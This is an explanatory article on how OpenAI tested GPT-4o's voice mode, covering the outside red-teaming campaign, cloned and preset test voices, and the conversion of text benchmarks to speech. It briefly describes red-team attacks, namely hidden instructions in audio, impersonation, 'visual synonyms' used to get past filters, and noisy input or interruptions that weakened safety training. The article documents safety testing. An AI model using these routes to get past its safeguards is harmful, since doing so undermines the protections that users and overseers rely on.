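# Synthetic and cloned voices in the testing of GPT-4o's voice mode

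## GPT-4o's voice mode and the people who tested it

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, an AI model, on May 13, 2024. The "o" stands for "omni" because the model takes in text, audio, images and video, and produces text, audio and images. At first the public could give it only text and images and got only text back. Spoken conversation came later, in a feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT called Advanced Voice Mode, which a small number of paying subscribers received at the end of July, as Axios (2024) reported. A newer model family, GPT-Live, took over as the default in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026).

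Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI tested in two ways how it behaved when people talked to it. More than 100 outside testers looked for ways to make the model misbehave. OpenAI also took text-only tests, turned the questions into audio with its own speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, and fed the audio to GPT-4o. Some of this synthetic speech used stock voices that OpenAI had made with hired actors. The rest imitated other real people, based on short recordings of them. Most of what the public knows about this testing comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated August 8, 2024. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

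### From a chain of programs to a single model

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's Voice Mode used three separate models. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) read the transcript and wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into audio. OpenAI's announcement of the new model, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), gives average waits of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because GPT-4 received only the transcript, it got no tone of voice, no background noise and no sign that several people were talking. It also could not laugh or sing in reply, because it could only write.

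GPT-4o is a speech-to-speech model, meaning it takes in and produces audio directly, without separate programs for transcription and speech synthesis. OpenAI trained one neural network on text, images and audio, and that network handles every input and output. The model can respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people answer each other.

Conversation in Advanced Voice Mode still went in strict turns. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the large model could not start its answer until a small program, the turn detector, guessed that the user had finished. A pause or a noise could make it guess wrong. GPT-Live does not need the detector because it is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time.

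The change from a chain to a single model matters a good deal for testing. In a chain, an accent can affect the answer only by changing the transcript. If the transcript is correct, the language model gets the same words whoever spoke them, so whether it refuses doesn't depend on the voice. In a speech-to-speech model, the speaker's accent, pitch and mood, along with any background noise, all reach the network that produces the answer. The model might therefore, at least in principle, refuse a request spoken in one voice and answer the same request spoken in another, and testing with text can't rule this out.

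In the old chain, the last program supplied the voice, and nothing the language model wrote could change whose voice it was. GPT-4o generates the sound itself, and OpenAI says it can generate a voice from a short clip in the input. The company therefore had to check for risks that a text model does not have. The model might imitate someone without permission, identify a stranger from a recording, or guess a speaker's intelligence or religion from their voice.

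### Preset voices, cloned voices and human recordings

Accounts of the testing involve several easily confused kinds of audio, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Voice Engine, OpenAI's TTS model, uses a text and a single 15-second recording of a person speaking to generate speech that closely resembles the speaker, according to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The recording is called a *voice sample*, and the resulting synthetic voice is called a *cloned voice*. The cloned voice can say words that the speaker has never said or even seen.

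A *preset voice*, which the system card also calls a "system voice", is one of the fixed synthetic voices that OpenAI offers its users. Each of these, too, is based on a real person's voice. For the first five ChatGPT voices, released in September 2023, a casting agency put out a call and received more than 400 submissions from actors. OpenAI chose five actors, flew them to San Francisco to record, and promised to pay them for as long as their voices remained in its products, according to its *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). Advanced Voice Mode had four preset voices when it reached its first subscribers. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to speak only in those voices and had built systems to block any other, according to a company statement that VentureBeat quoted.

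OpenAI used Voice Engine, which can clone voices, to power ChatGPT's preset voices too. Preset and cloned voices differ in who the speaker is and what that person agreed to. A preset voice comes from a professional who auditioned and knew what the job was, whereas cloning a voice requires only 15 seconds of a person's speech.

A *human recording* is audio of a person speaking the test question, with no synthesis. In the system card, OpenAI compares GPT-4o's scores on "human voices" with its scores on system voices. The "human voices" are clones that Voice Engine generated from samples of real speakers, though a reader could easily mistake them for human recordings.

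### Why OpenAI turned written tests into speech

Researchers have spent years building tests for language models, and nearly all of these tests are text files. OpenAI wanted to use several of them on the voice mode, including TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions; parts of MMLU, an exam in subjects that range from anatomy to world religions; HellaSwag, which tests common sense; and LAMBADA, which tests the continuation of a text. OpenAI also had its own written safety tests, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

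GPT-4o can read all of these questions as text, but its score on the written version doesn't show whether it behaves the same way when it hears them. OpenAI had trained it to refuse certain requests in text and needed to know whether it would also refuse them in speech. Testing this required a person or a machine to read the questions aloud.

People could have read the questions aloud, but recording them would have taken a long time. Testing 1,000 questions in 30 different voices, for example, would require 30,000 readings. At ten seconds each, that is more than 80 hours of finished audio, not counting retakes. If the developer then rewrote some of the questions, all 30 speakers would have to come back, whereas a TTS system needs only the new text. A TTS system also gives every voice exactly the same words, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the voice.

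OpenAI says that converting text to audio let it reuse its existing datasets and tooling, which greatly enlarged the set of tests it could run on a voice model. It does not mention the cost of human readers, but the two reasons are much the same, since the datasets were only reusable if speech was cheap to make.

Conversations with human testers could not have filled this gap. Each conversation is different, so they are a poor way to compare last month's version of a model with this month's. They are good for finding problems that no existing test covers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI combines human and automated testing. After outside experts find a weakness, staff use the experts' prompts to build a larger automated test, which they can repeat quickly and at little expense. For the image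 generator DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own. OpenAI also built automated tests from the testers' work on GPT-4o, but this time the material included speech.

### The red-teaming campaign of March to June 2024

Red teamers are people a developer engages to look for harmful or faulty behaviour in a model before release. OpenAI has worked with outside red teamers since DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4o, it reports working with more than 100, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They had access to the model from early March to late June 2024. The group grew during that period, as OpenAI had put it at more than 70 experts in mid-May.

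The system card lists 26 fields of expertise that the testers reported, including chemistry, law, child safety, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages). The list is identical to one OpenAI published when it invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts. Applications closed on December 1, 2023, three months before the GPT-4o campaign began, so many of the testers probably came from the network, though OpenAI does not say so. OpenAI pays members for the projects they join, and they work under non-disclosure agreements. Some might work as little as five hours a year.

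The campaign had four phases, and the testers worked on different checkpoints in each. Checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different points in its development.

| Phase | Red teamers | State of the model | Input | Output | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single turn |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple turns |
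| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates, with improved safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple turns |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple turns, in real time |

The four groups add up to 170 people, and OpenAI gives the total as "more than 100", so a fair number of people probably served in more than one phase. The system card does not confirm this or give dates for the separate phases.

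In the first phase, each conversation consisted of one prompt and one answer, so testers could not erode the model's refusals over several exchanges or lead up to a forbidden subject gradually. Such early access lets testers examine the model before most of its safeguards are in place. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that early versions are harder to use and that their behaviour does not represent the safety of the eventual product.

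In the fourth and last phase, testers used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, in real time, much as a subscriber would, and compared the final candidates with one another. All the earlier phases had run through an internal OpenAI tool, so the campaign's evidence on live spoken conversation in the actual product comes from the 65 people in this phase.

OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new kinds of risk and attack the safeguards as they were developed, with particular attention to speech. The subjects included erotic and violent content, fraud, impersonation, copyright and the emotional effect of a humanlike voice. Some findings had no equivalent in text. Testers got the model to repeat false claims and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and they worried that listeners would find these more persuasive than print, especially if the model was told to speak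 with feeling. They also noticed that it sometimes spoke languages other than English in a foreign accent. On rare occasions during testing, the model broke off and continued in a voice like the user's.

### The recordings the testers left behind

A red teamer who attacks a chatbot by speaking instead of typing leaves the developer a recording of their voice, accent included. OpenAI had good reason to keep such recordings, because audio is the most faithful record of a spoken prompt. OpenAI instructs its red teamers to document what they find, and according to Ahmad and colleagues, this documentation usually includes pairs of prompts and outputs.

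There is firmer evidence that OpenAI kept and reused at least some of the speech. Ahmad and colleagues write that the variety of voices and accents in the GPT-4o red-teaming data helped OpenAI create tests of the model's abilities and refusals across a range of voices. OpenAI also says it sometimes reused red-teaming data to test its safeguards on different voices. It published a clip in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

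By the summer of 2024, OpenAI had speech from testers with many different accents and a synthesiser that could imitate a person from 15 seconds of speech. Neither fact proves that it used the testers' speech in the synthesiser. The open questions include whether OpenAI cloned its own red teamers' voices or got the samples elsewhere, how it turned written questions into spoken ones, and whether GPT-4o did worse when a question came in a cloned voice than in a preset one. It is also far from obvious that scores on synthetic speech would hold for people talking into their phones. Another question is what the people whose voices OpenAI used had agreed to.

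## What OpenAI's documents say about whose voices were cloned

OpenAI has published how many voice samples it used to test GPT-4o with different speakers, but it has not said who most of the speakers were. The best evidence is in two passages in the system card and one in the white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, which together make it likely that some of the speakers were red teamers. However, all three passages are short and loosely worded, and this conclusion depends on how one reads a few phrases.

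### The 27 voice samples

To test whether GPT-4o would serve people with some accents worse than others, OpenAI used Voice Engine to ask the model test questions in a range of voices made from two sets of samples. One set had three samples of OpenAI's own system voices, and the other had 27 samples of English speech by people of different genders from many countries. OpenAI's only explanation of where the 27 samples came from is that it collected them in "two data campaigns". It does not name or date the campaigns, or say who took part or how many samples came from each.

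According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine makes every voice in the same way, and OpenAI does not retrain it for each new speaker, so system voices can serve as samples. Professional actors recorded a 15-second sample for each of the six preset voices that OpenAI offered to developers in November 2023. Cloning a red teamer's voice would have taken no more than a 15-second sample, so it was technically feasible. That isn't evidence that it happened, since a stranger paid to read a paragraph aloud would have been just as easy to clone.

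All the voices in this experiment spoke English, and OpenAI recommends in a footnote that future tests also cover other languages. The restriction to English doesn't help identify the speakers, because many of the red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, presumably also spoke English, with the variety of accents OpenAI wanted.

### How the white paper points to red teamers

The system card dates from August 2024. In November, Ahmad and colleagues discussed uses of red-teaming data besides exposing harmful answers. They explain that the GPT-4o data informed the safeguards that keep the model to its assigned voice, and the tests of those safeguards. They add that the range of voices and accents in the data "helped to create" tests for a range of voices, covering standard capability benchmarks and refusals. They refer the reader to the system card for details.

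The case for cloned red teamers runs as follows:

1. If the white paper is right, the system card describes the tests that the voices in the red-teaming data helped to create. Those tests involve a range of voices, standard benchmarks and refusals.
2. Only the accent experiment fits that description. In it OpenAI ran TriviaQA, HellaSwag and other standard benchmarks, along with a set of safety conversations, in the three system voices and the 27 others. OpenAI also turned its written safety tests into speech for a separate comparison, but there it mentions no range of voices.
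3. Voice Engine produced all of the user's speech in the accent experiment. GPT-4o could have heard a red teamer's voice there only if OpenAI had given Voice Engine a sample of it.
4. OpenAI made its system voices with actors, so any red teamer's sample must be among the 27.

Some circumstantial evidence points the same way. The red teamers came from 29 countries, which fits a set of speakers "from a wide range of countries". OpenAI also uses the word "campaign" for red teaming. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the OpenAI post that announced the white paper, defines a campaign as a specifically scoped effort to test a particular AI model or system, and the white paper defines it almost identically. In that sense, a "data campaign" could be a round of red teaming that produced usable data.

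Ahmad and colleagues are unlikely to have misunderstood which experiment the red-teaming data went into. Three of the four (Lama Ahmad, Sandhini Agarwal and Michael Lampe) are listed as contributors to the system card. In their acknowledgements, they thank Troy Peterson and Saachi Jain, whom OpenAI credits as the red-teaming lead and the audio safety lead for GPT-4o.

### Why the passages fall short of proof

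The weakest point in the argument is the phrase "helped to create", which could describe a much smaller contribution than a voice sample. Testers with strong accents might have shown OpenAI that it needed to test for accents, or which ones to include, and OpenAI could then have recorded other people. The white paper has an example of this looser kind of help. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and this prompted OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt a text and another decrypt it. Nothing suggests that the testers supplied the material for those later tests. In the system card, OpenAI likewise writes that the red teamers' data "motivated" several of its quantitative tests, which could mean that they supplied anything from an idea to the audio.

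The data may also include voices other than the testers' own. OpenAI asked the testers to explore impersonation, among other subjects, so some may have played the model recordings or imitations of other people.

The phrase "data campaigns" has another meaning at OpenAI. Two undated job advertisements show how the company's Human Data team, which gathers material for training and testing models, uses the term. The *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* would collect data with the help of researchers, outside vendors and "AI trainers". The *Program Manager, Human Data* would make sure that "human data campaigns" involving such vendors and trainers are completed. In this sense, a data campaign could have been a paid collection of voices, with no red teamers involved.

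The Research Program Manager advertisement mentions GPT-5, so it is probably later than the system card, and the term could have come into use in between. But OpenAI was already doing this kind of work in 2024, since it credits "human data" leads for GPT-4o. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of input voices so that the model would behave the same way whoever was speaking, and it doesn't say where those voices came from. One paid collection could have supplied voices for both training and testing.

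The idea that both campaigns were red teaming doesn't fit easily with the system card, which describes a single red-teaming effort with four phases. It isn't obvious which two of the four would count as "data campaigns". OpenAI had also used voice samples from unnamed people in late 2022, when it first developed Voice Engine and tested the synthesiser internally on what it calls a mix of public and private voice samples. Some of the 27 could in principle date from then, though nothing links them to that period.

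The two explanations are compatible. One campaign could have been red teaming and the other a paid collection, which would fit both the white paper and the count of two. OpenAI might also have asked some red teamers to record a sample separately from their attacks on the model. Identifying the two campaigns would settle most of this, but OpenAI has not done so publicly.

At least some of the 27 samples probably came from red teamers. The main reason to think so is that Ahmad and colleagues connect the red-teaming voices with this experiment. There is much less reason to think that all 27 did. Even if they did, and each came from a different person, 27 people would be only about a quarter of the more than 100 testers, so most of the red teamers' voices were not in this experiment.

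### Replayed recordings, borrowed prompts and cloned voices

OpenAI could have reused a red teamer's recording in at least three ways. It could replay the original recording, use only the words as a starting point for new tests, or clone the voice by having Voice Engine speak other text in it. These uses are easy to confuse because OpenAI's phrases about reusing "data" could cover all of them, but the evidence for each is quite different.

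A footnote in the web version of the system card, missing from the PDF, gives an example of how OpenAI "re-purposed" red-teaming data to test its safeguards on a variety of voices. The safeguard in this example is the voice output classifier, a separate program that checks whether GPT-4o is speaking in its assigned voice and stops it if not. The red-teaming data included conversations in several languages and helped OpenAI find that the classifier did not work equally well in all of them.

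That required no cloning, because the recordings already contained speech in the languages OpenAI wanted to check. The classifier also works on the model's output, not the user's speech, so the useful part of the recordings was probably GPT-4o's own voice. The footnote is therefore better evidence that OpenAI reused whole conversations than that it reused the testers' voices.

"Re-purposed" could also mean that OpenAI took prompts red teamers had spoken and had Voice Engine repeat them in many different voices, to test whether a safeguard that held for one speaker also held for others. In the card's description of its test methods, OpenAI writes that, in addition to the data from red teaming, it converted existing test datasets into speech. It doesn't make clear whether the red-teaming data also went through the synthesiser.

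OpenAI regularly builds new tests from testers' prompts, as it did for DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues also name GPT-4, but not GPT-4o, as a model for which it did this. The nearest equivalent in the GPT-4o system card is a remark that OpenAI sometimes used "insights" from red teaming to generate synthetic data on particular problems. That data probably included new prompts based on the testers' own, although an insight could be just the name of a weak spot.

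A test of this kind contains none of the tester's voice, and a preset voice can read the new prompts aloud. A developer can therefore build a large spoken test from red teamers' work without cloning anyone's voice.

OpenAI has published nothing about the cloning itself that is as specific as its footnote on the classifier. The evidence is indirect and depends on connecting the white paper to the 27 samples. The strongest evidence is that Ahmad and colleagues mention standard benchmarks as well as refusals. Replayed recordings could have explained the refusal tests, since red teamers spend much of their time asking a model for things it should refuse. But a person attacking a chatbot has no reason to read out hundreds of trivia questions. To test a red teamer's voice on TriviaQA, OpenAI would have had to bring the person back to read the questions or clone the voice, and the system card describes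 only synthetic speech in that experiment.

### The silence of staff and testers

OpenAI thanks nearly 100 red teamers by name in the PDF of the system card, and its own staff ran the experiment. Many of these people could say whether OpenAI cloned testers' voices, but none appears to have publicly confirmed or denied it.

The closest staff source is a talk by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors. In *Red Teaming AI Systems*, Ahmad (2024) discussed how human and automated testing complement each other and how OpenAI turns red teamers' findings into safeguards. Her examples came from image generation, such as users getting around content filters with "visual synonyms". She gave the talk on March 8, 2024, when the testing of GPT-4o had barely begun, and the summary published that October doesn't mention the model's voice or the 27 samples.

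The most informative account of a tester concerns Torin van den Bulk of the security company ControlPlane, who worked on GPT-4o and three later OpenAI systems. ControlPlane's case study, *OpenAI*, describes attacks on GPT-4o with specially constructed voice inputs, including hidden instructions in audio and attempts at impersonation. According to the case study, the red-team data from these projects became test harnesses (software that runs tests automatically), synthetic training data, and regression evaluations, which check whether a new version of a model has become worse. ControlPlane doesn't break this list down by model, and much of its account of the GPT-4o results repeats figures from the system card. The case study doesn't discuss whether OpenAI cloned van den Bulk's voice or anyone else's.

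In its later *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI again describes turning written prompts into speech to test a voice model, and again does not say whose voices it used. Non-disclosure agreements may prevent the testers from disclosing this, and a tester would not necessarily know what OpenAI had done with a recording after the campaign ended.

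## How a written test was turned into speech

OpenAI turned a text benchmark into a spoken one by changing the questions and answers from text to speech. The existing grader then marked the words of GPT-4o's spoken answer as text. One of OpenAI's example questions asks how much more light a telescope with a 50 cm aperture can gather than an eye with a 5 mm pupil. The telescope is 100 times as wide, so it gathers 100² = 10,000 times as much light. If GPT-4o answers "ten thousand times as much", the grader receives only those words from the audio.

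### Choosing questions that work aloud

Written benchmarks contain many things that people wouldn't normally say aloud. OpenAI considers equations and code unsuitable or awkward for speech, and it expects a synthesiser to lose information when a text relies on symbols or white space for its layout. As an example of bad input, it published a recording of a question about polynomials. The question defines an operation T, which turns p(x) into x·p(x), and an operation S, which turns p(x) into its derivative p′(x), and then asks what is true of the two combined. Only an apostrophe distinguishes p′(x) from p(x), and a synthesiser can easily skip it. Even if the synthesiser read everything correctly, the listener would have to remember several arrows and nested brackets. By contrast, the telescope question contains two lengths, which people often read aloud.

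OpenAI either avoided such material or rewrote it before synthesis. It kept 12 of MMLU's 57 subjects, including anatomy, virology, sociology and European history, and left out those with heavy mathematical or scientific notation. It also kept college physics, so some questions that were awkward to speak aloud may have remained. OpenAI then used a fixed random sample of questions from each benchmark, and it warns against comparing the scores with published ones.

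OpenAI avoided formulas because it thought users of Advanced Voice Mode were unlikely to dictate them. That is reasonable for a test of a voice product, but the spoken scores therefore cover only the part of each benchmark that is easy to say.

OpenAI hasn't published its rules for rewriting questions, but other developers have. *Voxtral* (2025), a paper from the French company Mistral, includes the instructions Mistral gave a language model for this job. The model had to write numbers as words and expand abbreviations, so that "JDBC" became "Java Database Connectivity". *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a similar procedure for training data, in which a language model kept each text unchanged, adapted it or rejected it.

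For *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned part of a multilingual version of MMLU into speech. Before the text was rewritten to be spoken, the synthesiser read a list that began "I. GATT; II. IMF" as "One GATT two I M F". Another question ended in a gap for the reader to fill, and the synthesiser stopped there. In the rewritten version, the question ended with the word "blank".

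*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stricter selection, made for the benchmark VERA. One language model removed questions that needed a diagram or required the listener to remember too much, a second rewrote the remaining questions, and a third scored the results. This process reduced about 22,000 questions to 2,931.

Rewriting also changes the test a little. Wei and colleagues replaced the formulas of two phosphate ions with their names, so the model doesn't have to decode the formulas. If a developer gives the original wording to the text model and the new wording to the voice model, part of any difference in scores may come from the wording.

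### How Voice Engine imitates a speaker

OpenAI showed Voice Engine to policymakers in the summer of 2023, shortly before putting it into ChatGPT. Late that year, a few partners began testing custom voices privately, under rules that required the speaker's consent. One company translated videos into other languages in the speaker's own voice, and doctors used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech. OpenAI announced these tests on March 29, 2024, a few weeks after the first red teamers got access to GPT-4o. Custom voices were still not widely available in June, when OpenAI explained how Voice Engine worked.

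OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts. According to OpenAI, the model learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given text, allowing for different voices, accents and speaking styles. It has therefore already learned a great deal about speech in general before it receives a sample of a new voice.

Besides the new text and the 15-second sample, the model probably needs a transcript of the sample. OpenAI lists the inputs as the sample "and the corresponding text". That phrase could mean only the new text, but comparable systems also use a transcript. The transcript lets the model match the sounds in the sample to words and infer how the speaker pronounces them.

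The sample requires no retraining, so the programmer Simon Willison compared the method on his blog to prompt engineering (steering a language model through its input). He had assumed that OpenAI's main voices came from training on much longer recordings.

Voice Engine generates the audio by diffusion. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how the speaker in the sample would say the text.

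OpenAI has not published the model's design in detail, but researchers have described similar systems much more fully. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (Zadorozhnyy, Goksen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good recent account. "Zero-shot" means the system can imitate a speaker who was not in its training data. Flow matching, like the closely related diffusion method, turns noise into speech in steps.

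These systems represent sound as a grid of numbers that describes the audio moment by moment. Call the grid for a real recording f, and call a grid of random noise of the same size ε. During training, the system mixes the two:

x_t = t·f + (1 − t)·ε

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the recording. At t = 0.25, it is one quarter speech and three quarters noise. The direction from the noise to the speech is f − ε. Training hides part of the recording and teaches a neural network to predict this direction for the hidden part from the noisy mixture, the clean version of the unhidden part, and the text.

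Generating new speech is the same task with a different gap. The voice sample is now the visible part, and the sentence to be spoken is the hidden part. The system fills the whole grid with noise, has the network predict the direction v, and moves a small distance h that way:

x_(t+h) = x_t + h·v(t, x_t, c)

The letter c stands for the sample, its transcript and the new text. In the systems that Zadorozhnyy and colleagues tested, the process took between 4 and 32 runs of the network. The system then discards the part of the grid for the sample and turns the rest into audio.

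Zadorozhnyy and colleagues found that the discarded stretch can drift from the real sample during generation and make the new speech worse. Resetting that stretch to its correct value before every step improved most of the results.

Clarity was judged by word error rate, which is the number of wrongly inserted, dropped or changed words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. On a standard set of English sentences, a speech recogniser (software that transcribes speech) had a word error rate of 1.87% on human recordings and 1.89% on the output of F5-TTS, an openly available system. With the correction, F5-TTS's rate fell to 1.61%. Good synthetic speech is therefore about as easy to transcribe as human speech on ordinary sentences. OpenAI has published no such figure for Voice Engine.

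Symbols are harder to turn into speech. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a different design, in which a language model first plans the speech as tokens, at 12.5 per second, and a flow-matching model then fills in the acoustic detail. Two years after OpenAI's polynomial example, its developers still gathered special training data for numbers, symbols and mathematical expressions.

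### Why a clone has an accent

A model that fills a gap in a recording has to make the new part fit the rest. If the speaker in the sample has a deep voice and a French accent, the most probable continuation has both. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that when Voice Engine generated English from a sample of a French speaker, it produced a French accent.

Researchers often treat the copying of a sample's accent as a problem. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, tried to stop the accent from carrying over into speech in another language, which is unwelcome in dubbed films. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, note how hard it is to separate an accent from timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice. To weaken the accent, they had to alter the network's internal activity while it was generating speech. The copying was useful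 for OpenAI's accent test, because one short sample could give every test question the speaker's accent.

However, a cloned voice may have a weaker accent than the person it copies. In *Singlish, Can or Not?*, Kukanov and Chai (2026) gave samples of Singapore English speakers to two systems, Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3. The systems reproduced the speakers' timbre but shifted their accent toward generic English. On a measure of accent similarity where 1 means identical, Chatterbox's speech scored 0.51 against real recordings of the same sentences by the same speakers, and 0.64 after training on 50 Singaporean speakers. A speech recogniser adapted to Singapore English had a word error rate of 17.3% on the real recordings, 11.5% on speech from Chatterbox before this training, and 19.2% on speech from CosyVoice 3.

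Human listeners noticed something similar in Mandarin. For *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with a standard accent. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for the accented speakers. They also thought the accented clones sounded less like the people they imitated. The researchers suggest that cloning softens the accent.

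A clone can also have the wrong accent, which *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) calls "accent hallucination". The paper cites an experiment in which people distinguished recordings of their own voice from synthetic versions with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and by prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech.

None of these studies tested Voice Engine, which may have preserved accents better or worse than the systems they tested. If it also softened accents, the 27 cloned voices were easier for GPT-4o to understand than the 27 speakers would have been, and OpenAI's test would underestimate the difficulties of people with strong accents. OpenAI has not published any measurement of how well the clones preserved the speakers' accents.

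### Thousands of clips, some of them wrong

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts it used, but even 1,000 prompts in 30 voices would make 30,000 clips. If each voice sample lasted 15 seconds, all this audio would come from seven and a half minutes of human speech. Wei and colleagues used the stock voices of a Google synthesiser, so they needed no voice samples. They produced up to 28 versions of each question by varying the language, the accent, the speaker's gender and the order of the answers.

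Nobody is likely to listen to 30,000 clips, so some faulty ones will probably stay in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that a mistake in its results may come from GPT-4o or from a synthesiser that failed to convey the text. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let g be the share of garbled prompts, e the model's error rate on clean prompts, and e′ its error rate on garbled ones. Then

measured error = (1 − g)·e + g·e′

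Suppose the synthesiser garbles 3% of the prompts, and the model gets 10% of the clean prompts wrong and 70% of the garbled ones. The measured error rate is 0.97 × 10% + 0.03 × 70% = 11.8%, so the garbled prompts make the voice model look 1.8 percentage points worse than it is.

If Voice Engine misreads a formula in every voice, all the voices' scores fall by about the same amount, so the error mostly cancels out when OpenAI compares one voice with another. It still distorts a comparison between speech and text, because the text prompts aren't garbled.

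Garbling that depends on the voice is worse for an accent test. Suppose the synthesiser garbles 1% of prompts in the system voices and 5% in the cloned ones, with the same e and e′ as before. The measured error rates would be 10.6% and 13%, even though GPT-4o handled both kinds of voice equally well.

In a safety test the distortion can go the other way. Here e might be the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely. The model will hardly ever give harmful help with a request too garbled to follow, so e′ may be close to zero. With g = 3%, e = 5% and e′ = 0, the measured rate is 4.85%, and the model looks very slightly safer than it is. Garbled harmless requests could make the model look worse on a test of over-refusal (declining a harmless request), if it turns them down because it can't make sense of them.

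OpenAI gives no value for g and doesn't say whether it checked the clips for errors. Wei and colleagues checked theirs with two speech recognisers and kept the lower word error rate for each clip. Of 12,000 English clips, 1.5% had a rate above 20%. The share was around 10% for Chinese and Korean.

Many of these apparent faults were the recognisers' own mistakes. People listened to 98 of the English clips in which both recognisers had found an error, and judged six to be seriously wrong. Clips in which both found an error made up 9.3% of the total, which puts g at roughly half a percent. It may be lower, because clips with high error rates were over-represented among the 98. With e and e′ as above, a g of half a percent adds 0.3 points to the measured error. But this synthesiser was newer than Voice Engine, and it read questions that a language model had rewritten for speech.

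Transcribing the audio and comparing the transcript with the original text has become a common check. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) applied it to prompts from MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems, all converted to speech with a later OpenAI synthesiser. Only two transcripts had more than 30% of their characters wrong. For one source of prompts, *TiCo* (2026) kept only clips with a word error rate below 10%. For another, made up of creative-writing prompts with unusual names, the researchers listened to every clip because the speech recogniser misspelled names that the synthesiser had pronounced well.

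The check can overcount errors or miss them. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), a study of rare words, reports that synthesisers appeared to make two to three times as many errors as they really did, though the researchers had not yet confirmed this with human listeners. A recogniser can also hide an error by producing the expected text instead of what was spoken. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors* (2026) covers Chinese news phrases that the researchers chose as likely to be misread. Human listeners confirmed 55 misreadings by one synthesiser, and the recogniser had produced the expected text for 46 of them. The check is good at catching clips that break off or turn into nonsense, but it can miss a misread number or name.

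### From GPT-4o's answer to a score

In the accent tests, GPT-4o always answered in the same preset voice, "shimmer". Only the user's voice changed, so the reply's voice could not have caused differences in the scores.

OpenAI then scored the text of the answer. For its written safety tests, it ran a transcript of the spoken reply through the same rule-based classifier it used for text. It doesn't explain how it obtained the transcripts. If it used a speech recogniser, transcription errors could also have affected the scores.

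Spoken answers can also confuse a grader that expects written ones, because the transcript may have "ten thousand" where the answer key has "10,000". Lin and colleagues therefore converted transcripts back into written notation, turning "f of sixteen equals fifty four" into "f(16) = 54". They then had a text version of GPT-4o grade each answer three times and took the majority verdict. On 1,000 answers, its judgments matched those of human graders 97.8% of the time. OpenAI doesn't describe a comparable conversion step.

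A transcript records only the words of an answer, so a polite refusal and a mocking one with the same wording get the same score. A correct answer also gets the same score if it is in the wrong voice or has strange noises behind it. OpenAI recognises that text doesn't capture background noise, sound effects or unexpected voices in the model's output, so it used the voice output classifier to examine the audio directly when it tested for unauthorised imitation of a voice.

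OpenAI's moderation program, which blocks certain harmful content, had the same weakness as the tests because it worked on transcripts of the conversation. OpenAI notes in a footnote that its measures against erotic and violent speech were not designed for sounds such as moans, screams and gunshots. It had some evidence that GPT-4o tended to refuse requests for sound effects, but a test that scores only transcripts would probably miss the sounds if the model did produce them.

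### What the synthetic user didn't do

OpenAI also doubts whether synthetic prompts represent what people send to the voice mode. It varied the accent, but it says its method may not capture intonation, emotional tone, background noise or cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time). Any of these could change the model's behaviour.

During internal testing and red teaming, OpenAI saw what it calls anecdotal signs that GPT-4o's safety training held up less well when the input was low quality, noisy or had echoes, or when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. A clean clip that Voice Engine made in advance includes none of these conditions.

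A developer could easily add some of them without going back to human speakers, by mixing traffic noise or an echo into a finished clip or playing a second voice over the first. The wording is harder to fix. People who talk to a phone hesitate, correct themselves and start again, but Voice Engine read out sentences written for a text benchmark. Even a perfect clone of a speaker's voice would have asked the telescope question more fluently than most people do.

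## Results for preset voices, cloned voices and text

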